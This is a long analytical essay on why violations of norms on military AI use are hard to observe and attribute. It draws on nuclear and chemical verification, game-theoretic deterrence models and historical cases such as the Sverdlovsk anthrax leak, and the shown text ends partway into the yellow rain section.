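# Observability and attribution of violations as conditions for norms on AI use

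## Why nuclear and chemical attacks are visible and AI use is not

Norms on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about what states, armed forces and companies should do with the technology and what they should not. Some appear in United Nations resolutions, others in joint statements by heads of government or in the terms that AI companies set for their customers. Hardly any are backed by inspections. The main deterrent is the prospect that others will learn of a violation and think worse of the violator. This deterrent is strong for nuclear and chemical attacks, which leave physical evidence, but weak for many uses of AI, which leave none that an outsider can reach.

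### Basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what certain actors should or should not do, whether or not a treaty backs it. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as nearly unthinkable and do not openly weigh the benefits of doing so. The standard example is the nuclear taboo, which *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo consists of the belief that such use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald also calls it a "bright line" norm because a state has either used nuclear weapons or it has not, and everyone would know.

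Observability is how likely others are to learn that a violation took place. Attribution means establishing who is responsible, to a standard that others accept. A violation can be observed without being attributed. For example, doctors may recognise a poisoning within a day while governments argue for years over who ordered it. Reputational damage is what a violator loses, such as allies, customers, votes or cooperation, because others now think worse of it.

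*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) lists three conditions that help a norm spread: important actors are willing to adopt it, others can verify compliance, and there is some way to enforce it. The paper notes that states can condemn a violator but often have few tools to punish one. It also describes "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to gain standing but does not change its behaviour. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on condemnation and the harm it does to a violator's reputation, and states can only condemn violations they notice. A deep taboo may restrain even an actor who expects to go unnoticed, but most norms on AI are too new to have that effect.

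### How investigators establish nuclear and chemical use

A nuclear explosion sends energy through rock, water and air, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can pick it up. The CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the ban on nuclear tests, runs a worldwide detection network. According to CTBTO's *Verification regime*, the network has more than 300 facilities and uses four technologies. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect sound waves too low for humans to hear, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

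Analysts use the waves to work out when and where the blast occurred and roughly how large it was. They can also tell it from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards on all sides at once, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. To tell a nuclear blast from a very large conventional one, they also need to detect radioactive isotopes. *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Attribution was easy because the tests took place underground on the country's own soil and its government announced them. An attack on a city would be obvious without sensors, but they would help identify the attacker, along with radar tracks of the missile and isotopes in the debris that can indicate where the material came from.

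Chemical weapons leave evidence in soil, bodies and metal. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, test soil and rubble for the agent or what it breaks down into. The nerve agent sarin breaks down into an acid that lasts far longer than sarin and has almost no other source. Investigators also take blood and urine from victims, because nerve agents bind to proteins in the blood and leave a marker that laboratories can still detect weeks later. They collect the remains of munitions, which show how the agent was delivered and sometimes whose arsenal it came from. More than one laboratory analyses the samples, and inspectors document every handover so that tampering can be detected. A government can still reject the findings, but it then has to offer another explanation for the chemical evidence.

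### The act, the actor and the AI's role

To hold a state or company responsible for violating a norm on AI use, others must establish what happened, who did it and what role AI played. For a nerve-agent attack, the first two are enough, because the forbidden weapon is part of the attack and the same samples provide evidence of both.

Suppose that a cruise missile destroys a three-storey building in a border town and kills 40 people. Within a week, journalists match videos of the impact to satellite images and fix the place and the minute. Fragments carry part numbers from a missile that only one neighbouring state owns, and a third country's radar followed it from that state's coast. This settles the act and the actor. Now consider three accounts of how the building became a target:

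- An analyst studied it for two weeks, and a commander approved the strike after a legal review.
- A decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides, put the building on a list of 300. An officer approved the entry after 20 seconds.
- Software chose the building and sent its coordinates to the launcher with nobody in between.

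The missile, warhead, coordinates and crater are the same in each version. In the first two, the attacking state could truthfully say that a human approved the strike. In the third, it could make the same claim falsely at little risk, because the evidence that would expose the lie (server logs, messages and the memories of the staff on shift) is inside its own headquarters. Outsiders faced the same lack of evidence in 2026, when they asked what part software had played after a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

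Sweijs and Romansky give technical reasons why AI use is harder to see than a nuclear or chemical attack. Adding AI to a weapon may not change how it looks. Operators can switch some systems between AI and non-AI modes, and a software update can alter a system after an inspector has left. AI can also be used at any stage between gathering intelligence and firing, so even an observer who knows that an army owns the software cannot tell how far it shaped a particular strike. Sweijs and Romansky do not think secrecy makes verification impossible, and they cite a project in which Britain and Norway worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. But those inspectors had a willing host and a physical object to examine, and someone investigating a past targeting decision would have neither.

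A dispute of this kind followed the fighting in Libya in March 2020. According to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had attacked militias with the Kargu-2, a small drone that hovers and then dives into its target. The panel said the drones had attacked autonomously, without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully carries out the drone's missions, but it had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement shows what the drone could do, but not which mode anyone selected for the attacks.

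Even people inside the operation may not know how much the AI influenced a decision. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, observe that many machine-learning systems are opaque to the engineers who built them, so an operator may not know which factors produced a recommendation or how much weight each carried. Logs can often show that someone used the software, but even complete logs may not show how much its output determined the decision.

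### The norms now in play

The norm with the most prominent backers is that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the US and Chinese leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have described a similar commitment as long-standing policy. The UN General Assembly made the broadest statement in a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not initiate launch decisions on their own.

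*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports 118 votes in favour of the text, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Russia called the discussion premature, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits. Pakistan, which abstained, pointed out that nuclear states differ in how much they disclose about their command systems. Mennesson and Harjani note that these states have long been reluctant to disclose any details. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. Some of the states that say they support human control have therefore resisted a text asking them to show how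 they maintain it.

The norm that humans should exercise judgement over lethal force has wider support but is vaguer. Bode traces it through principles that a UN expert group agreed in 2019, the call to action of a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, and a US-led political declaration of the same year. Negotiators have since moved slowly towards something firmer. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). They chose "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate", and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) adds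 that the instrument's legal status is unsettled.

None of this settles how much human judgement is enough. Operators of air defence systems sometimes have only seconds to authorise an attack, and Bode argues that through decades of such practice, armed forces have come to accept limited human control as adequate. Two observers with full access to the same control room could therefore disagree about whether they had seen a violation.

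Companies have stated norms of their own. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, told the US military in early 2026 that it would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. But a developer may see little of what its customer does in classified work. The large developers also forbid users to seek help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Older law supports the ban for chemical and biological weapons, since the conventions on them already bar member states from helping anyone in any way to make them.

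| Norm | What a breach would be | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision over nuclear launch | Software starts a launch, or an officer confirms its advice without checking | Before a launch, nothing; afterwards, a missile like any other |
| Human judgement over lethal force | Software picks the target and nobody makes a real decision | The strike, and perhaps an unusually fast run of strikes |
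| No fully autonomous weapons (company rule) | A customer puts the company's model in a weapon that needs no operator | Wreckage that could have flown without an operator, but rarely whether it did |
| No mass domestic surveillance (company rule) | An agency runs a model over citizens' messages and movements | Usually nothing; sometimes arrests that nobody can trace to the model |
| No AI help with weapons of mass destruction | A model helps someone to make a pathogen or a nerve agent | The attack, if one follows, but not the help |

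Sari and Evans say the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform, let US forces raise the volume and tempo of their operations in Iran. Outsiders can count strikes, but a fast run of them is weak evidence of AI use, because more aircraft or more analysts would also raise the count. AI help with weapons of mass destruction is a special case, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of the conversation. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it, the developer has no such record.

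### Norms on conduct and norms on method

A norm on conduct prohibits an act, such as striking a school or gassing a town, and observers can tell it was broken without knowing whether AI was involved. A norm on method restricts how someone decides, for example by forbidding them to let software choose the target, so detecting a violation depends on seeing the AI's role.

Most of the law of armed conflict deals with conduct in this sense. Sari and Evans call it technology-agnostic because most of its rules apply whatever equipment an army uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from military objectives whether they use a paper map or a targeting algorithm, and they keep that duty when they delegate a task to a machine. If investigators can show that a state deliberately struck a working school with no military use, they can condemn the state without examining its servers.

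The nuclear taboo shows that a norm against a particular means can also take hold. Tannenwald points out that conventional bombing can, in aggregate, destroy as much as nuclear weapons do, so the taboo singles out the weapon rather than the scale of the destruction. It prevailed over the traditional military argument that technology is morally neutral and everything depends on how it is used. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can fairly cite this precedent, but they lack two of its advantages. Observers can tell from an explosion that a nuclear weapon was used, but they can't tell from a strike what software was behind it. Human control also comes in degrees, so it doesn't provide a line as sharp as the one between nuclear use and non-use.

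The distinction between conduct and method is imperfect. Mass surveillance is conduct, and agencies hide it well with or without AI. The law also sometimes covers method. Whether a strike on a school was a crime or a mistake depends partly on what the attackers knew and checked, and Sari and Evans argue that operators who rely on outputs they cannot vouch for may breach their legal duties. An investigator who wants to assign guilt, and not only record a wrong, may again need the server logs.

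Many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons mainly object to a machine holding the power of life and death, even when it picks a lawful target. Dropping norms on method and judging only results would be simpler, but it would not address that objection. In the nuclear case, outsiders would also have no result to judge until the launch.

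## What formal models say about punishing violations that are poorly seen

A norm can survive even if many violations go unnoticed. How many depends on what violators stand to gain or lose and how much they care about the future. Game theorists have made this relation exact in models of rules that no court enforces. The models also show why blaming the innocent weakens a norm, why witnesses often stay silent, and why better evidence sometimes makes matters worse.

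### The detection threshold

In a simple model, a state has promised to let humans choose its targets. As long as others trust the promise, the state receives a benefit worth c in each period, such as shared intelligence or access to an ally's technology. Breaking the promise adds a gain of g in that period, for example from faster strikes. With probability p, the others detect the violation, attribute it correctly and end their cooperation for good, which leaves the state with nothing from then on. Otherwise, cooperation continues. The state values the future less than the present, so it multiplies the value of anything one period away by a discount factor d between 0 and 1.

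A state that always complies receives a stream of benefits worth V = c/(1 − d) in total. A single violation brings in g at once but carries a probability p of losing everything from the next period on, which is worth dV today. Compliance pays if

dpV ≥ g, which is the same as p ≥ (g/c) × (1 − d)/d.

The right-hand side is the detection threshold. If c and g both equal 1 and d is 0.9, the threshold is 0.11, so the others need to catch only about one violation in nine. It is this low because the violator risks a stream worth 10 for a gain worth 1. These numbers are illustrative.

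To hold the state responsible, the others must establish the act, the actor and the AI's role. The detection probability p is therefore the chance of establishing the act, times the chance of then identifying the actor, times the chance of then showing what the AI did. If each chance is 0.95, p is 0.86 and the norm holds easily. If the chance of showing the AI's role is only 0.10, p falls to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.09. This is below the threshold, so the norm fails even though the others nearly always know what happened and who did it.

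Better satellites or radar would not help here, because even with perfect evidence of the act and the actor, p would still be only 0.10. Raising the chance of showing the AI's role from 10% to 12.5% would be enough.

A state that violates the norm in every period will probably be exposed eventually, but exposure can come too late to deter it. At p = 0.09, the probability that it has been exposed does not pass 50% until the eighth period. Until it is exposed, the state collects 2 per period instead of 1, and constant violation is worth about 11 to it, against 10 for compliance.

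The threshold depends on the assumptions. A more patient state, with d at 0.95, has a threshold of 0.05, so even p = 0.09 would deter it. Doubling the gain from cheating doubles the threshold to 0.22. The assumption most favorable to the norm is that exposure ends all cooperation. States often can do little more than condemn a violation, and allies rarely cut every tie over one breach. If exposure removes only a quarter of the violator's future benefits, the threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.44.

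### False accusations

In the example so far, compliant states never suffer. Now suppose that in each period the others wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, and end cooperation with it too. This does two kinds of damage. Compliance is worth less, because it may end in punishment anyway: V falls to c/(1 − d(1 − f)). And cheating adds less to the risk of punishment, because some of that risk exists regardless. The condition becomes

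d(p − f)V ≥ g.

If p is 0.15, the other numbers are as before and there are no false accusations, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.35. This exceeds the gain of 1, so the norm holds. With a modest false accusation rate of f = 0.05, V drops to 6.9 and the left-hand side to 0.62, so the norm fails even though the others are as good at catching violators as before.

| False accusations per period (f) | Value of complying (V) | Detection probability needed (p) |
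|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 0.31 |

With these numbers, each percentage point added to the false accusation rate raises the necessary detection probability by two points. This matters for norms on AI use because a strike caused by a human analyst's mistake can leave the same crater as one caused by a program's mistake. Observers frustrated by weak evidence may decide to condemn on suspicion, which raises both p and f. If the evidence cannot separate the guilty from the innocent at all, p equals f and no amount of condemnation deters anyone.

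Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why a group may need to punish even when guilt is uncertain. They modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm tempted to overproduce weighs the extra profit against a higher risk of setting off such a price war. If the firms set the trigger and the length of the price war correctly, the added risk offsets the extra profit and no firm cheats.

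Price wars still break out, because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but each takes part anyway because it gains nothing by holding back while the others compete. If low prices had no consequences, each firm would have a reason to overproduce next time. So when monitoring is poor, keeping the rule involves some punishment of the innocent. Green and Porter contrast this with a cartel that divides its market by territory. Its members would quickly notice anyone selling in another member's territory, so nobody does it and no punishment is needed.

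Shorter punishments reduce that loss but also weaken deterrence. In the example with f = 0.05, suppose an accusation suspends cooperation for five periods instead of ending it. Compliance is then worth 8.4 instead of 6.9, but the detection probability needed to deter violations rises from 0.21 to 0.37.

States could in principle copy the cartel by agreeing that an unusually fast run of strikes suspends certain forms of cooperation, whatever the software did. But a government would then have to punish a partner it believed innocent and defend this to its voters, which is harder than sitting out a price war. A handful of allies who share a targeting platform might manage it, but it is hard to imagine the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons doing so.

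### Why witnesses may not punish

In these examples, the others punish every violation they detect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod dropped that assumption in a 1986 simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

Axelrod's norms game has 20 players, who take turns choosing whether to defect. Defecting gains a player 3 points and takes 1 from every other player. For each opportunity to defect, the game randomly draws a chance between 0 and 1, and each other player has that chance of seeing the defection. A player who sees it can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. Players differ in boldness, which is the highest chance of being seen that they will accept, and in vengefulness, which is how often they punish defections they see. After every four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves,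 the least successful leave none, and a few random mutations occur.

In the long run the norm usually collapses. Everyone benefits from punishment, but only the punisher bears the loss from carrying it out, so vengeful players fall behind those who leave punishing to others. Once vengefulness has died out, bold players can defect safely. The main problem in this game is that too few players are willing to punish, not that violations are poorly seen. If all 19 neighbours punished whatever they saw, a defector would expect to lose more than it gained as soon as the chance of being seen passed about 2%.

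Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. Axelrod concluded that this could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo, who had far more computing power, ran the model for much longer and found that the starting conditions made no difference in the long run. With Axelrod's settings, metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported the original result. On this evidence, metanorms can help but are not reliable.

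Metanorms, which punish people for failing to punish a defection, also depend on visibility. In Axelrod's game, the chance that another player notices a witness's failure to punish is the same as the chance of seeing the original defection. When that chance is 1%, a witness can expect to lose at most 1.6 points by not punishing, but would lose 2 points by punishing.

A government is in a similar position when its spies discover that an ally let software choose its targets. Speaking up would strain the alliance and might expose the source, and if the government stayed silent, hardly anyone would learn that it had known. Governments have kept quiet about other states' violations for reasons like these. A realistic value of p therefore has to include the chance that whoever finds the evidence is willing to use it.

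### When better attribution strengthens deterrence

If weak attribution is the problem, better attribution looks like the obvious cure. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found that this depends on which kind of error shrinks. They had cyberattacks in mind. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

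- A false alarm is a sign of an attack that never took place. In 2018 the US Democratic Party's national committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to run a test.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. The Stuxnet computer worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders.
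- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 US investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Attackers in the model compare their gain with how much attacking raises their risk of retaliation, which is the same difference between p and f as above. The defender retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of hitting the right one outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent one.

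The defender's suspicion depends on the technical evidence and on how often each suspect tends to attack, so one state's aggression reduces suspicion of the others. Suppose the evidence fits two states equally well and each attacks at 20% of its opportunities. Ignoring false alarms, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If the first state starts attacking at 60% of its opportunities, the second becomes only 25% likely to be guilty, although its own behaviour has not changed. The second state then faces less retaliation, so it attacks more, which somewhat reduces suspicion of the first.

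Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which US officials said Russian military intelligence carried out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a habitual suspect. In their model, attackers imitate states that are aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal that implicates such a state is especially convincing.

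Four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence in the model. The defender can detect more of the attacks that it can attribute with certainty, reduce false alarms, or improve detection without changing the quality of identification. Less obviously, the defender also gains if it now fails to detect attacks that it used to blame on the wrong party, because those misleading signals weakened its evidence against others.

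Two other improvements can backfire. One is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but the signal pointing to Israel is right 76% of the time and the signal pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right. Iran acts on both signals, which deters some attacks. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The signal pointing to Saudi Arabia is no longer reliable, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the accuracy of the signal pointing to Israel also falls below 75%. Iran now detects more attacks than before but retaliates against none,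 and both states attack whenever they can.

The other is refining a signal that was already good enough to act on. In the paper's example, the United States is the defender and North Korea is the only attacker. At first, US analysts rely on whether an attack comes from North Korean servers, and the United States retaliates often enough to hold the attack rate to 25%. The analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, the United States always retaliates. When they don't, they start to suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates half as often as before. North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

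Server logs that show what a program recommended and what the officer did would be the AI equivalent of the snippet in the second example. If diplomats come to regard such logs as the normal standard of proof, they may become less willing to act on witness statements and patterns of strikes, which are usually all they have. An army that keeps its logs secret would then be safer from punishment than it was before anyone asked for them. But records that let a compliant army show that a human chose the target would reduce false alarms, which helps in every version of the model.

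The argument about cover carries over less well, because it applies only where the actor is in doubt, as with an unclaimed drone or a cyberattack by AI agents. When everyone knows whose missile it was, suspicion cannot shift from one state to another. The remaining uncertainty is whether a violation took place, and the relevant errors are false alarms and detection failures.

In the model, giving the defender a harsher means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will use the milder option where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. For example, a defender that can issue a statement of concern may do so instead of imposing sanctions. The defender also does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy. The best policy is tougher than responding case by case after some signals but not all, and may be more lenient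 when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The defender should focus its extra effort on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

These conclusions hold if attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement in that evidence can only help the defender. The model also assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it identifies the attacker, and Axelrod's game suggests that this assumption is optimistic when the victim is somebody else. Laboratory experiments on punishment under uncertainty separately test whether people behave as such models predict.

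### The cost of too much publicity

*Image Versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2016) studies the opposite danger, that others see too much. In its model, an authority wants people to contribute to a public good. People contribute partly because they care about the good, partly because they have private information that it is worthwhile, and partly to improve their image. The authority can make contributions more visible at no cost, and people give more when it does.

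But the authority also needs to learn whether the public good is worth having, so that it can set its own spending and rules. Unless contributions are anonymous, the total reflects how much people worry about their image as well as how much they value the good, and the authority cannot separate the two. Ali and Bénabou found that some privacy is therefore always optimal, even if the authority is entirely benevolent, and that the best level of privacy is higher where values change quickly. They give the example of companies under pressure from activists, where outsiders struggle to tell which "responsible" practices do any good and which are for show.

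Norms on AI use are new and still changing, so the warning has some force. If armies advertised a minimum time for human review of each target because critics expected it, nobody would learn from their compliance whether the extra seconds saved any lives, and a useless rule might last for years. The argument does not apply to acts that the authority always wants to prevent as far as possible, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, a case that Ali and Bénabou set aside. Outsiders also see far too little of most uses of AI in war for excessive visibility to be a problem there.

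### Whether an internalised norm needs detection

All of these models assume that an actor complies because of what others will do. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, think this leaves out the strongest kind of restraint. In Tannenwald's account, a norm changes leaders' interests and their sense of who they are, as well as their incentives, until they stop considering the forbidden option. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state for most of the 1960s, later wrote that if the United States had used nuclear weapons again, it would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, found such use largely unthinkable and made it known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first.

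The models can include an inner penalty, m, for breaking the norm, made up of guilt, disgust or damage to the actor's self-image. The net gain from a violation is then g − m, and the threshold becomes p ≥ ((g − m)/c) × (1 − d)/d. If m is at least as large as g, the threshold is zero and the norm holds even if violations are never detected. Weaker convictions also help. In the first example, where p was 0.09 and the threshold 0.11, an inner penalty equal to a fifth of the gain lowers the threshold to just under 0.09, and the norm survives. The strongest argument for the constructivist view is therefore that belief can make up for poor detection even when it is too weak to sustain the norm alone.

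It is unclear whether a new norm can acquire such force when nobody sees it broken. The nuclear taboo took about two decades to form. Tannenwald reports that around 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, and that no particular stigma attached to the weapon in 1945. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not share the emerging taboo, and in 1953 Dulles told colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo" from these weapons. They held back because of public opinion in the United States and abroad. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger later felt similarly constrained by the beliefs of others. Public opinion could restrain these men only because the public would have known at once if they had used the weapons, so the norm depended on near-certain detection while few leaders had internalised it.

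Visibility also helped the taboo to grow. Tannenwald describes four ways it developed: pressure from social movements, diplomatic campaigns to discredit a rival's weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and a habit of non-use that hardened into an obligation. The largest early protests were against test explosions, whose fallout scientists could measure. By 1953 they had found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk products. A habit of non-use can create an obligation only if people can tell that nobody has used the weapon. Of the four, only the conscience of individual leaders doesn't depend on what others can observe.

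The nuclear record cannot show whether internalised norms restrain unseen conduct, because no leader could have used a nuclear weapon in secret. Another of Tannenwald's examples is more relevant to that question. The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued that non-use is a prudent tradition, which a single violation could easily disrupt, and not a taboo. Tannenwald replied that leaders spoke of it as a moral obligation and that real taboos can survive violations. The taboo on paedophilia, for instance, was no weaker after the 2002 revelations of abuse in the US Catholic Church. That is a fair reply to Sagan, but the abuse had gone on for a long time inside an institution that professed the taboo and concealed the offences, so even a strong taboo evidently does not stop everyone who expects to stay hidden.

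Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, distinguish five mechanisms that scholars tend to lump together as "rational" or "normative". They note that the taboo itself covers both moral conviction and fear for one's reputation. The right-hand column below applies their distinctions to detection.

| Mechanism | What prevents nuclear use | Would it work if nobody found out? |
|---|---|---|
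| Cost | The damage that retaliation would do | No, because the victim must know whom to hit |
| Credibility | The belief that the other side would carry out its threat | No, for the same reason |
| Taboo, as conviction | The weapon is unthinkable in itself | Yes |
| Taboo, as reputation | Fear of a backlash at home and abroad | No |
| Noncombatant immunity | It is wrong to kill civilians indiscriminately | Yes for those who believe it; for others, only if the deaths become known |
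| Contestation | Actors argue over which norms apply and build support for their reading | Partly, because public argument needs known cases |

Only conviction clearly restrains people when violations can't be seen, and its strength is disputed even for nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin review survey experiments in which many Americans supported a nuclear strike when it promised to be more effective than a conventional one. Norms against targeting civilians had a larger effect in a rerun that added information and arguments about ethics and law. In another survey, Russian respondents rejected even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, which suggests that some people object to the weapon itself and not only to the deaths it causes. But these surveys measure the opinions of ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

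Contestation is a particular problem for norms on AI. Goddard and Larkin argue that campaigners who condemned nuclear weapons as indiscriminate may have helped the advocates of small, accurate ones, who can now present their weapons as humane. Supporters of AI targeting can likewise argue that software hits the right building more often than tired analysts do. An officer who sincerely believes this may feel no guilt about approving a target after 20 seconds, and may even feel a duty to trust the machine. In the model, m is then zero or negative, and the norm depends entirely on detection.

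Individual engineers, analysts and officers hold convictions about AI, though their institutions may not. They may refuse to take part in a violation, which raises its cost. If they also tell others about it, their conviction raises p as well as m.

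## Historical cases of hidden and disputed violations

The chance of detecting a violation, which the formal models represent as a number, has in practice depended on autopsy notes, weather records, defectors and the willingness of governments to publish what they know.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it permits research for peaceful or protective purposes. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, then broke it on a huge scale by expanding a secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines. It kept the programme hidden for nearly two decades.

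An accident nearly exposed the programme early on. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city east of the Ural mountains. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten or handled infected meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned it at roadblocks, while the KGB confiscated the hospitals' records. US officials blamed a military plant, but according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Soviet and Russian officials insisted for ten years that the cause was natural.

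The cover story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep did die of it south of the city that spring. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to specialists in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several others who heard them thought their case was plausible but needed more evidence.

In May 1992 a newspaper quoted the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in the year of the outbreak, but he gave no details, and a senior Russian disarmament official soon cast doubt on the statement. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) settled the matter with other evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They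 started from a list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families, and compared it with gravestones, interviews with relatives and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* describes those autopsies, which consistently showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, not swallowed them.

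The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

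This established that the facility had released the spores, but not what it had been doing with them. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped, an amount that could have come from an experiment permitted by the treaty. The facility's officials said they had been working on a vaccine, and the wind would have carried spores from a vaccine laboratory in the same way.

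Insiders revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a far larger programme than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later published a detailed account. Britain and the United States first confronted Moscow in private, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet government denied the charge. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

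By then the state that had broken the treaty no longer existed, so it faced almost no consequences. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors. The convention remained in force and gained members, but it still has no inspectors.

Physical evidence survived the cover-up, and Infection Control Today reports that researchers later reconstructed the anthrax strain's genome from victims' preserved tissue. Nobody could similarly reconstruct a server log that an army had deleted.

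### The yellow rain accusations

While the real Soviet programme stayed hidden, the United States accused Soviet allies of a different violation that probably never happened. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig claimed that Laotian and Vietnamese forces were attacking Hmong villages in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia with toxins. Two official reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks since 1975 and identified the toxins as trichothecenes, which certain fungi produce. Refugees most often described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some handed in samples.

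*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reviews the evidence piece by piece. Meselson and Robinson had both disputed the charge since the 1980s and were not neutral, but much of their case rests on the US government's own declassified telegrams.

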